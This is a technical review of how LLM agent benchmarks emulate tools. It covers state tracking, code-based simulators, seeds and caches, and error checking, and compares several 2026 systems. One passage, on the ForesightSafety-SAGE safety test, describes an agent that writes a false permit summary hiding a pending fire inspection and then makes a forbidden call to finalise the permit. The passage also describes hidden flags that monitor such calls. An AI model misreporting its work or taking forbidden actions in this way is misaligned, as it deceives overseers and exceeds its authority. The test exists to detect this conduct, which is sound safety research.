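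Another version, trained only on calls that change something, reached a higher overall state match of 47.5%, but it produced no correct messages for calls that failed or changed nothing. An agent using it could receive a success message for a rejected payment while the stored balance stayed correct. Liu and colleagues chose the version with the more balanced training data, which avoids this problem but has a state match about two points lower.

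Liu and colleagues then used the chosen emulator in place of the larger models in EnvScaler's pipeline for building environments. In Song and colleagues' design of the pipeline, one model sends 100 test calls to each new program and another judges whether the program behaved as expected. The pipeline keeps programs that pass at least 85% of these checks. With the emulator, the number kept rose from 191 to 204 (6.8%), and Liu and colleagues report that costs fell by more than 90%.

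A higher pass count does not show that the programs are better, because a more lenient checker would also pass more of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is partly circular, since the emulator's training data resembles the material the quality filter assesses. They also did not run the same agents with both the emulator and the original programs, so the emulator's effect on agents' scores is unknown.

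## Emulators that keep an explicit record of state

The emulator in *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, receives a structured list of starting facts and notes on how they should change, such as "remaining_inventory decreases after each booking". But no component stores the updated inventory, so the emulator has to work it out from earlier messages.

Other systems store the updated state separately. They differ in how much of the work they leave to a language model, and a hotel booking can illustrate the consequences. Suppose a hotel has one free room at 120 dollars a night. A user with 300 dollars books it for one night, then cancels and pays a fee of 20 dollars. The correct states are:

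| | Free rooms | Booking | User's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | None | $300 |
| After booking | 0 | Active | $180 |
| After cancellation | 1 | Cancelled | $280 |

Each call changes three facts, and Liu and colleagues found that models usually get the state wrong when a call makes that many changes.

### A language model in place of a database

Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, describe a test that PayPal built for shopping and account-management agents. They wanted to score each run by its final state, as benchmarks with real databases do, without building a database. As an example of the work involved in building such a benchmark, they cite AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code.

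In their method, proxy state evaluation, each scenario lists the user's goal, the initial facts, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. One instance of a language model emulates the tools. Another, the state tracker, maintains a structured record that stands in for the database:

response = M(initial facts, current state, call)

new state = M(full history, including the new response)

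The tracker changes the record only when a call is meant to change something and the response indicates success. It rebuilds the record from the full history each time, instead of editing the previous one, so that errors do not accumulate. When the conversation ends, a judge compares the final record and the agent's messages with the outcome specified in the scenario. Gecko, the emulator by Zhang and colleagues, also updates an estimated state and compares it with the user's goal, but it does so to let agents rehearse a plan before they use real tools.

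In the hotel example, the emulator might omit the fee and report a full refund. The tracker would probably then record a balance of 300 dollars, since the response reported success. Or the emulator might get the refund right while the tracker leaves the number of free rooms at zero. The emulator would then reject a second booking. The tracker may correct the number at the next call, because it starts again from the full history, but it could also make a new mistake about an earlier call.

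The judge can return three verdicts: the agent completed the goal, the simulated user caused a failure, or the agent caused a failure. It has no verdict for a failure that the emulator caused, so a run that fails because of the missing room counts against the agent or the user.

### What the reported error rates cover

A second judge checks for tool hallucinations, meaning information that the emulator made up. It found them in 1.33% of runs with the default tracker and 3.61% with GPT-4o, a weaker model, as the tracker. The difference is about twice its standard error. Randomly removing initial facts also raised the rate, and removing more raised it further. The emulator's accuracy therefore depends in large part on a carefully written scenario.

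This rate probably understates state drift, because Chuang and colleagues count a response as a hallucination only if neither the initial facts nor the agent's request supports it. If the emulator still shows one free room and 300 dollars after the booking, its response contradicts the booking but agrees with the initial facts, so they would not count it.

In a separate, more direct check of the state, three people examined 50 of the tracker's updates, each made just after a tool call, and judged 92% correct. With a sample this small, the true rate could be between about 81% and 97%. Accuracy may also be lower on calls that change something. For example, if half of the 50 calls only looked up information and the tracker got all of those right, it was correct on 84% of the others.

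Chuang and colleagues report that people agree with their judges more than 90% of the time. In a sample of 50 conversations, two experts and the judge all gave the same label 94.7% of the time for tool hallucinations, and equally often for information made up by the simulated user. Agreement was lower, at 82.7%, for goal completion, the score used to rank the agents. The three figures average 90.7%, which may be the basis for the reported "more than 90%".

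The 82.7% also cannot be a share of 50 conversations, because 41 would be 82% and 42 would be 84%. It matches agreement in 124 of the 150 comparisons between pairs of raters. If that is how the team calculated it, and the labels were yes or no, all three raters agreed on 37 conversations, or 74%.

### When the tracker and the judge share a model

By default, the same OpenAI model plays the user, emulates the tools, tracks the state and judges the result. If it wrongly treats refunds as full, it could record 300 dollars as the tracker and then accept that figure as the judge. The expected final state gives the judge an independent reference, but only for the facts it lists. If a scenario requires a cancelled booking but leaves out the balance, the judge may miss the incorrect refund.

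Chuang and colleagues tested two other combinations of models. The table gives the percentage of goals completed. "Simulators" refers to the simulated user, the emulated tools and the state tracker.

| Agent | GPT-5 simulators and judge | GPT-5 simulators, Gemini judge | Gemini simulators and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, further trained | 77.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
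| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 53.8 | 64.6 |

The five agents rank in the same order every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gains the least when Gemini replaces the GPT-5 simulators. Both results are evidence against the idea that a model favours agents from its own family. Chuang and colleagues conclude that they have ruled out circular bias.

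That conclusion is too strong, because every agent scored lowest in the one setup where the judge came from a different family than the tracker. This could be because a judge tends to accept mistakes that its own model would make, or because Gemini is a stricter judge and an easier simulator. Testing Gemini simulators with a GPT-5 judge would complete the crossed design and help separate these explanations.

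The setup also affects the gaps between agents, but not their order. The further-trained Qwen model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.3 points in the first column and by 9.4 in the last. With Gemini as the judge in both cases, replacing the GPT-5 simulators raised scores by 4.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the agent.

### A rule about which facts can exist

*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGen, another PayPal system, which generates conversations for training agents. A language model called the state manager maintains the state, which may contain only facts that were there at the start or that an authorised tool call created. The emulator must treat this state as the truth, so it must find a booking that is in the state and return an error for one that is not.

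response = M(tool instructions, current state, call)

new state = M(current state, call, response)

The rule is an instruction in a prompt, and a model can fail to follow it, although Khedar and colleagues write that it eliminates the most common kind of hallucination "by construction". They run the state manager at temperature 0 to make its updates more consistent, but acknowledge that it "is still an LLM, not a database".

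In the hotel example, the rule forbids the emulator from reporting a second booking that nobody made, but it does less to prevent outdated facts from staying in the state. If the manager fails to release the room after the cancellation, the count of zero free rooms still has a permitted origin, because it came from a legitimate booking. At the next call, the manager works from this incorrect state without the full history that might reveal the mistake. Khedar and colleagues say that changes to several records and partial rollbacks may cause inconsistencies, and a cancellation with a fee involves both.

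StateGen's main result is an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding tool-call hallucination over 49,331 conversations. On two other sets of conversations, about customer-relations software, the averages were 8.62 and 7.93. Khedar and colleagues present the main result as evidence that the rule works, but the judge scored whether the agent had invented tool calls, parameters or results. An agent that accurately repeats a booking invented by the emulator could still get full marks. The team also reports no comparison with a version that lacks the state manager, and has not checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

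The system's purpose also affects how accurate it needs to be. A developer generating training data can discard conversations that score badly, but an evaluator who discards failed runs may remove the hardest tasks, or more runs from one agent than from another.

StateGen checks each scenario before generating any conversations, a step that would be as useful in an evaluation as in training. A program first looks for contradictions, such as a user who disputes a charge when the initial facts contain no transaction. A language model then checks whether the goal is achievable and whether the amounts agree. StateGen treats an omitted transaction as nonexistent, so a gap in the scenario would lead to a false failure.

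### Code that checks a model's changes

Some systems use a model to determine what a tool call does, but ordinary code to check and apply changes to the state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such emulator, Trace2Env, built for cases where the original environment is unavailable but records of past runs survive. A model first turns the records into a reference book of tools, rules and examples. During a run, the emulator uses this book to propose a response and a list of state changes. Code tries the changes on a copy of the state and commits them only if they satisfy the known constraints.

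In the hotel example, such a check could reject a balance of minus 20 dollars or a second booking of the same room. It could catch a full refund only if the reference book contains the rule about the fee.

Long and colleagues tested Trace2Env on 100 household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. An agent completed each task with an emulator, and the researchers then repeated its actions in the real game.

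| | Success with the emulator | Success when repeated in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompted emulator | 97% | 3% |
| Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |

The same agent succeeded in 93% of tasks in the real game. Almost none of its successes in the ordinary emulator were real, but an evaluator who saw only the success rates with the emulators would have thought that the ordinary emulator slightly inflated the success rate. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support. The ordinary emulator reported that the object was in place and stayed consistent with that false report for the rest of the run. Trace2Env correctly left the object in the agent's inventory, and the agent then found the valid command.

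Trace2Env also had a reference book based on 40 successful runs, so the improvement does not come from the stored state alone. In a separate test of single responses, the full system scored 75.9 out of 100, but without the reference book it scored 70.8, barely above the ordinary emulator's 69.5. Gains were smaller in a more complicated science game, where the share of tasks that succeeded on repetition rose from 45% to 60%.

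The simulated websites in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leave even less to the model. Code handles scrolling, navigation and typing, and a model proposes changes only at marked events such as placing an order. Each marker lists the database fields that the event may change, and code rejects any other change. Without this validation, the share of updates that broke one of the environment's rules rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. The websites are for training agents, but the result suggests that evaluators should also enforce such rules in code rather than rely on a prompt.

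### Code that computes the responses

In the third design, code holds the state and also produces the response, so no language model takes part in a tool call:

(response, new state) = F(current state, call)

A language model may still write the emulator's code. For *MCP-Persona*, a benchmark of personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and the office platform Lark, the team set up test accounts on real tool servers and wrote valid calls by hand. A model then made invalid versions of these calls, for example by leaving out a required field or exceeding a limit. The team ran both kinds on the real servers and gave the recorded responses to a model, which wrote a Python simulator for each tool. Each simulator checks that the items a call refers to exist, and it saves the state after every change.

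The team tested the simulators on 50 recorded calls to Lark, half of which had succeeded on the real server, and compared the results with those of simulators based on documentation alone.

| | With recorded calls | Documentation only |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Invalid calls rejected | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Same outcome as the real server | 94% | 58% |

The recordings help, but the 94% covers only 14 tools from one application. The team also loaded the correct state before each call. This was reasonable for testing the code's logic, because a missing user or calendar would have caused an unrelated failure, but it meant the test could not show whether errors build up over a run. A result can also agree on success or failure and still have wrong details, such as a successful cancellation with the wrong refund.

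In the hotel example, code that correctly implements the cancellation releases the room and adds 100 dollars to the balance every time. But if all the recorded cancellations were free, the model that wrote the simulator would have had no evidence of a fee, and its code would refund 120 dollars in every run. The code might also refund the money twice if the agent cancels twice and the recordings contain no such case.

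These errors are emulator bias rather than noise, so retries and extra runs don't help. But a developer who finds one can reproduce it, correct it once and rerun every agent.

### Code-based state in a safety test

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses code to run the tools in 1,072 safety scenarios. The tool functions update a state held in memory and return invented observations without contacting any real service. They also set flags that the agent cannot see. One might record that the agent checked whether it had approval, and another that it called a forbidden tool.

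If the hotel agent is allowed to cancel only after the user confirms, the code can flag a cancellation call made without confirmation. It flags the call itself, so the attempt is recorded even if a random false failure follows. In ToolEmu, such a failure could hide the attempt.

The flags mostly depend on which tool the agent calls, so they can miss harm done through a permitted tool. In one scenario, an agent reviewing a building permit sees that a fire-safety inspection is still pending, then uses a permitted tool to write a summary claiming that there are no blocking problems. The flag appears only one turn later, when the agent makes a forbidden call to finalise the permit. Jia and colleagues therefore also have GPT-5.4 judge the whole run. The flags agreed with the judges, GPT-5.4 and three other models, on about 81% to 85% of runs.

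People also found it hard to judge whether the agent had acted safely in some of these runs, even with an exact record of what it did. Two annotators gave the same label to 80% of a sample of 160 runs. GPT-5.4 matched their label in 85% of the runs on which they agreed.

Other parts of the test still vary between runs. GPT-5.4, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, plays a user who pressures the agent and adapts each message to what the agent has done, so two agents with identical tools can face different pressure. GPT-5.4 also helped write the scenarios and any missing tool specifications, so the main judge could share assumptions built into the test. Judges from other companies reduce this risk.

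The tools may be too reliable. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their environments cannot fully reproduce the unreliability of real tools, and they plan to add controlled failures. A run also has at most four turns by default, so the state has little time to become complicated.

### Repeatability, unforeseen calls and cost

The table compares how the designs respond when an agent repeats a call in the same state and when it makes a call the designers did not expect.

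| Design | Same call, same state | Unforeseen call | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tracks the state (Chuang and colleagues) | Response and new state can both vary | Plausible response, possibly wrong | Two model calls per tool call |
| Model follows a rule about facts (Khedar and colleagues) | Can vary, though the manager runs at temperature 0 | Plausible response, or an error if a fact is missing | Two model calls per tool call |
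| Model proposes changes, code checks them (Long and colleagues) | Can vary within the limits of the checks | Response based on similar past calls | Past records and one or more model calls |
| Code computes everything (*MCP-Persona*) | Same result, apart from random identifiers and times | Usually an error | Building and testing each tool |

None of the results for the first two designs isolates emulator noise. Chuang and colleagues ran each scenario ten times, but the agent, the simulated user and the tools could all vary between runs.

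Code is the most repeatable option, but it handles unforeseen calls worst. If the hotel agent asks to cancel breakfast and keep the room, a simulator without that function must reject the request, even if the real hotel would accept it. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the code records a call to an unknown tool without running anything. An emulator based on a language model can respond sensibly, but the state may have no place to record the change. Trace2Env can change only the kinds of facts that its reference book lists. It treats a fact missing from the state as unknown, whereas StateGen treats it as false. Trace2Env's approach avoids some false failures but makes it easier for the model to invent facts.

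The first two designs are quick to set up but take more computation to run. A run with 20 tool calls needs 40 model calls for the emulator and the tracker, besides those for the agent, the user and the judge. The tracker of Chuang and colleagues also rereads the whole conversation each time. If every tool call adds 500 tokens (word fragments) to the history, the tracker reads 105,000 tokens over 20 calls. A manager that reads a 1,000-token state and the latest 500 tokens each time reads only 30,000, but it can't use the full history to correct an old mistake.

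Emulators written in code require most of their work before the first run, and language models are reducing that work. *Agent World Model* (2026) used an automatic pipeline to generate 1,000 environments with databases, though a generated environment doesn't necessarily behave like any real service. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) starts from real tool servers and repeatedly tests and revises Python versions of them.

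An evaluator can use different designs for different tools. *ToolSpace* (2026), which generates environments for agents, uses databases and code for tools that create, change or delete something, and stored results for tools such as web search that need no lasting state. For the hotel, an evaluator would write code for bookings, cancellations and payments, where one wrong fact can affect every later call. A model could still answer questions about the neighbourhood, as long as its answers cannot change the booking.

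## Seeds, caches and replay: GroupTravelBench and Firefly

If an emulator can invent details about a hotel's neighbourhood, one agent may read that the street is quiet and the next that it is noisy. Evaluators can try to prevent this by fixing the emulator's random seed, or by storing tool responses and replaying them.

### What a seed and temperature 0 fix

A language model draws each token using pseudo-random numbers. A seed is the starting value for those numbers, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers. At temperature 0, the model uses no random numbers. Neither a fixed seed nor temperature 0 guarantees that the model will compute the same token probabilities each time.

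Those probabilities can shift with the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of addition changes between identical requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the hardware splits up long sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names the radix cache in SGLang, a program for running models, as another cause. This cache reuses computations from earlier prompts that began with the same text.

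Thinking Machines sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers replaced the code that does the sums with a version that adds in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

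An evaluator who runs the emulator on their own hardware can therefore remove this source of noise. With a hosted model, the evaluator depends on the provider. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, developers can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by repeating the same seed and settings. Each response includes a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI alters its systems. In an older guide, OpenAI expected this to happen a few times a year. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

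Some of these controls are disappearing. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the seed is deprecated in the Chat Completions interface and missing from the newer Responses interface. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page recommends Responses for new projects. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, and OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator could set an emulator's temperature to 0 and unknowingly get ordinary random sampling.

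A fixed seed cannot make a run repeatable once the provider has withdrawn the model. OpenAI announced a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which StableToolBench adopted as its judge. The date for GPT-5, which Chuang and colleagues used to emulate tools and track state, is 11 December 2026.

### Coding agents at temperature 0

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation in an agent's score. They combined three models with two sets of agent software, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. They ran each combination on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at 0, for 60,000 trajectories in total. The table gives the standard deviation of the share of tasks solved, in percentage points.

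| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not lower the variation for any of the six agents. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance, but a large reduction would probably have been visible.

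Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the point at which two runs of the same task diverged. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, which is still very early in a long trajectory. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B generated the same 93 tokens before continuing with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

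These agents used real tools, so the figures do not measure emulator noise. They are still relevant because an emulator is also a language model running on the same kind of software. Tool responses are often short, and a response of 30 tokens has fewer chances to diverge than a long list of hotels or a page of reasoning.

Temperature 0 also changes what a model does. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An emulator could change in a less visible way. Suppose a real booking service times out on 5% of calls, and the emulator has correctly learned to give a timeout a 5% probability. At temperature 0, it returns a success every time. This removes some of the emulator's noise but biases it toward success, so agents that handle timeouts well lose their advantage.

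### Why a shared seed is not a shared environment

Even if inference were repeatable, using the same emulator seed for every agent would not give them the same environment. Suppose an emulator wrongly rejects a payment whenever its next random number is below 0.05, and the seed's first two numbers are 0.62 and 0.03. One agent pays the electricity bill immediately, so the emulator draws 0.62 and accepts the payment. Another checks the balance first, which uses up 0.62, so the emulator draws 0.03 for its payment and rejects it.

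Restarting the sequence at every call would give both payments the same random numbers, but the payments could still get different responses. Most emulators take the conversation so far as input, and only the second conversation contains a balance check. The response probabilities therefore differ, so the same random number can select a different response.

A better method is to calculate the seed from the call and the state:

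seed = hash(run number, state, call)

A hash function turns its input into a number that looks arbitrary but is always the same for that input. If the emulator also reads only the state and the call, every agent that makes this payment from this state in run 7 gets the same response. Checking the balance doesn't change any facts, so it no longer affects the payment.

This makes comparisons more precise as well as fairer. For two agents,

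variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

When both agents receive the same lucky and unlucky responses, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which increases the covariance. If each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of their difference is 2.8 points when the scores are independent, but only 2.0 when their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the evaluator needs half as many runs for the same precision. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers.

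With this formula, an identical retry after a false failure would fail the same way forever, because the failure leaves the state unchanged. Adding the number of earlier attempts to the hash fixes this. The run number also has to vary, because a single set of random draws would put the same chance events into every result. The method also needs an explicit record of state, and it treats "London" and "London, UK" as different calls unless software first standardizes the arguments.

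A cache can achieve the same consistency without repeatable inference, and it keeps working after the provider retires the model that generated the responses. But a cache has no response for a call that hasn't been recorded, so the environment needs another way to handle it.

### GroupTravelBench simulates the missing response

The agents in *GroupTravelBench* plan trips for groups of travellers in China, using ten tools for maps, flights, trains, weather and web search. The cache holds 253,533 responses. Each tool has its own file, in which the cache key is the call's arguments in a standard format. On a cache miss, the software takes these steps:

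1. An embedding model converts the arguments into a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
2. A search finds the eight recorded calls whose numbers are most similar.
3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads those calls, their real responses and the tool's specification, and writes a response at temperature 0.
4. The software saves the simulated response in a separate log.

Because simulated responses stay out of the main cache, one agent's run cannot alter what a later agent receives, as it could in StableToolBench with saving turned on. But the simulator may have to answer the same uncached call again in the next run. The benchmark's paper describes the results as deterministic, but temperature 0 does not guarantee determinism unless the inference software also removes the effect of batching.

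Agents differ widely in how often they miss the cache. The last column multiplies each agent's calls by its miss rate.

| Agent | Tool calls per task | Cache hits | Simulated responses per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12.3 | 37.7% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 20.0 | 61.7% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.3 | 62.6% | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.8 | 66.8% | 11.2 |

Nearly two thirds of the information GPT-5.1 gets from its tools is simulated, compared with a third for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Simulation errors could therefore confound a comparison of the two models.

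To check for this, the team ran the same four agents with live services answering the missed calls. Group utility, which measures how well a plan meets the travellers' wishes, changed by at most 0.07 on scores of about 7 to 10. The average of the other four metrics changed by at most 0.55 points out of 100. The team calls these differences "well within inter-trial variance", but for GPT-5.1 they were larger than the standard deviation over three trials. With simulation, its utility was 0.07 higher (standard deviation 0.02) and the average of its other metrics was 0.55 higher (standard deviation 0.21). GPT-5.1 also had the largest share of simulated responses, so a small bias is plausible, though it is too small to affect the ranking of these four agents.

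As with StableToolBench, steady scores do not show that the simulated facts are correct. One check compares a plan's costs with what the tools returned, and the judge verifies that prices and times can be traced to a tool response, so an agent that copies an invented train fare passes both.

### Firefly can refuse to answer

For *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a cache for training and testing agents on 993 tools from 240 real servers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the tools, recorded every call, and then wrote tasks whose answers appear in the recorded responses. One task is to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. The recorded solution looks up each domain with `whois_lookup` and finds the years 1994 and 1997.

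When an agent's call does not exactly match a recorded call, software retrieves the most similar recorded calls and a Qwen3 model decides how to handle the new one. The table shows the outcomes for 124,765 calls made by a small Qwen3 agent at different stages of training.

| Situation | What the agent receives | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments identical to a recorded call | The recorded output | 33.1% |
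| Same meaning, such as a search term in the plural | A recorded output chosen by the model | 18.4% |
| Minor difference, such as CSV instead of JSON | A new response based on recorded outputs | 13.8% |
| Different meaning from every retrieved call | An error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues report that, excluding errors, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were byte-for-byte copies of real outputs. Of all calls, 51.5% returned such copies, and about 67% required the model to make a decision.

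An exact copy of a recorded response can still be wrong for the call. If the model treats a flight search for 12 May as equivalent to a recorded search for 21 May, the agent receives real flights for the wrong day. The model's decision can also vary between runs, so the same call can return a real record once and an error the next time. Only 34 of 5,270 generated JSON responses failed to parse.

Lu and colleagues made retrieval prioritize calls from the task's own recorded solution because some tools return different results each time. A weather tool may have given 14 degrees in one recording and 19 in another, and only one matches the expected answer. This priority keeps each task solvable, but it also fits the environment more closely to one particular solution.

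### One unseen call under both policies

Suppose an agent working on the domain question looks up amazon.com with `whois_lookup`, then tries `domain_history` for netflix.com. The real tool would return the registration year, but the cache contains `domain_history` calls only for other domains.

Under GroupTravelBench's policy, the simulator reads eight histories of other domains and writes one for netflix.com in the same format, but it has to supply the year from its own training. The agent answers correctly if the simulator writes 1997, but if the simulator writes 1998, the agent reports a four-year gap and fails, although it did nothing wrong. The agent has no reason to check the year, because the response looks like the tool's other responses.

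Under Firefly's policy, the model should return an error because none of the recorded calls concerns Netflix. No false year enters the conversation, and the agent can still solve the task by going back to `whois_lookup`. But it has lost a turn, and an agent that concludes the records are unavailable fails. The policy penalises a valid strategy because the exploring model had not tried it.

Firefly would probably handle a `whois_lookup` call for "www.netflix.com" better than GroupTravelBench would. Firefly's model can match the domain to a recorded entry and return that entry unchanged, whereas GroupTravelBench's simulator has to write a new entry and could make a copying error.

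### Whether rejection punishes good strategies

Lu and colleagues argue that Firefly's errors fall mostly on bad calls. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare each call with the recorded ones. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed in a major way. In successful runs, 75.8% matched the recorded solution exactly, 10.4% had minor differences and 13.8% had major ones, so some agents succeeded despite leaving the recorded path.

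The pattern is not conclusive, because wrongful rejections would also produce it. If the simulator rejects a valid but unusual call and the agent then fails, that run adds a major difference to the group of failed runs. A more direct test would be to send a sample of rejected calls to the real servers and count how many return information that would have helped the agent.

Firefly's policy could also confound comparisons between agents. Reinforcement learning on Firefly's training tasks raised the small Qwen3 agent's success rate on 200 held-out tasks from 28.1% to 41.5%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 42.2%. Unlike Claude, the Qwen3 agent had practised with this simulator and could have learned what kinds of calls it accepts. Some of the improvement is clearly more general, since the agent's score on MCP-Atlas, a separate benchmark, rose from 19.4% to 26.0%. But the near tie with Claude may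 not hold on live servers.

The choice of model behind the simulator also affects scores. Lu and colleagues re-evaluated 15 versions of the agent, replacing the Qwen3 model that ran the simulator and judged the answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success rates rose by 4.2 points on average, while a larger Qwen3 model lowered them by about one point. The order of the 15 versions stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.96 between the original and Claude results. Because Claude took over both roles, the rise could come from fewer wrongful rejections, a more lenient judge, or both. Versions of one agent also tend to make similar calls, so the order may be less stable among agents that work differently.

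Evaluators can depend less on either policy by recording more real responses. GroupTravelBench logs missed calls, which researchers can later send to the live services. To keep the evaluation fair, they would need to collect every agent's misses and rerun all the agents with the enlarged cache. New recordings can also contradict old ones, for example if a train fare rose between September and November.

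### When a cached read follows a write

Replay works in both GroupTravelBench and Firefly because their tools only look things up. GroupTravelBench's ten tools change nothing, and Firefly excludes servers that keep state between calls. Many of the tools that matter most in agent tests, such as those for payments and file editing, do change things.

Suppose an agent checks availability for 12 May at the hotel with one free room, and the cache returns one room. The agent books it, then checks again. The second check has the same arguments as the first, so a cache keyed only to the arguments returns one free room again. The recorded response became stale when the agent made the booking. A careful agent may conclude that the booking failed and try again. The cache would then replay the same confirmation, although a real hotel would refuse a second booking.

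Here the careful agent does worse than one that never checks, as it did with random false failures. The contradiction appears in every run, so repeating the test does not reveal it.

Adding the state to the cache key solves the problem:

key = (tool, arguments, state)

The check before the booking and the check after it now have different keys. But if the key contains the whole state, every booking also makes the stored weather forecast unusable, and the hit rate falls sharply. A smaller key includes only the facts that the tool reads. The key for an availability check would include the number of free rooms, the key for a balance check would include the account, and the key for a weather forecast would include neither. The evaluator then has to list correctly what each tool reads and changes, because with one entry missing the cache returns stale responses again.

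Firefly, which matches requests by meaning, would also need to confirm that the relevant facts are still the same before reusing a response. Its model could treat "rooms on 12 May" and "availability for 12 May" as equivalent and return the earlier output, even where exact matching would have found no match.

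## Checking emulator output for errors: SynthTools and Memphis

Caches, seeds and an explicit record of state prevent some emulator errors, but an evaluator still has to find the rest. An evaluator who checks responses before the agent sees them can replace the bad ones. Checking after the run is too late for that, but it can show whether an error changed the result.

### Checks before the response reaches the agent

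Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, used language models to invent 85,447 tools for training agents, such as a calculator for option prices. None of these tools exists as working code, so an emulator plays all of them. It handles each call in two stages:

1. **Validating the parameters.** Ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required arguments and their types. A language model then checks what the code cannot, such as whether the start date comes before the end date and whether the customer exists in the stored facts. If either finds a problem, the emulator returns an error message and stops.
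2. **Generating the response.** If the call concerns the stored facts, the model works out the answer from them, for example that a flight has no seats left. Otherwise it makes up realistic data in the documented format.

A hotel search for 31 February, which StableToolBench's emulator might answer with a list of rooms, should fail at the first stage.

To test the emulator, Castellani and colleagues used ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs with known correct responses. They gave the emulator the same starting facts and sent 161 calls to 20 of the tools. The emulator matched the program on 151 calls (94%), and on every call for 14 of the tools. Most mismatches occurred because the emulator and the program checked for errors in different orders. If a call has both an expired login and an invalid date, for example, the program may report the login while the emulator reports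 the date. The agent then sees a different error first, which could change its next call. The 94% does not measure state drift, because the calls were tested separately rather than in long runs.

The team also filtered out tools that the emulator handled badly. The emulator answered eight to ten calls per tool, many of them deliberately invalid, and a second language model checked the responses against the tool's description. It found no errors for 57% of tools and one error for another 32%. Removing tools with more than one error left 73,883. The paper gives the emulator's overall accuracy in this test as both 86% and 94%, but the number of errors per tool implies 93% to 95%.

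False failures, in which the emulator rejected a valid call, made up 58% of the errors. Another 32% had the right status but wrong or malformed content, and 10% were false successes. Castellani and colleagues consider this mix favourable for training data, because a rejection can trigger a retry while a false success would go unnoticed. In an agent test, any false failure that the checker misses still causes the problem described earlier. Errors on valid calls came mainly from documentation that omitted how the tool should behave. Dropping tools with such documentation makes a test more reliable but less realistic, since real tools can also be poorly documented.

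The checker was right in 680 of 698 cases. However, the team had constructed 200 of these cases, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Zhang and colleagues' results from the emulator Gecko suggest that errors of meaning are much harder to catch than formal ones. Rules caught every formal error in a call's arguments, while three language models caught only 63% to 71% of errors in meaning, such as a company name where the tool expects a stock symbol.

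The remaining emulator errors mainly caused a judge to miss successful solutions. The judge recognised 96.7% of successful solutions with real tools but only 91.3% with emulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases.

Checking every response does not guarantee a sound run. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a program validated each of the simulator's decisions before the agent saw it. Two experts still agreed that the simulator had made a task-critical error in 3 of 60 sampled sessions. Usually the simulated user had ended the session, an ordinary action, while the agent was still working.

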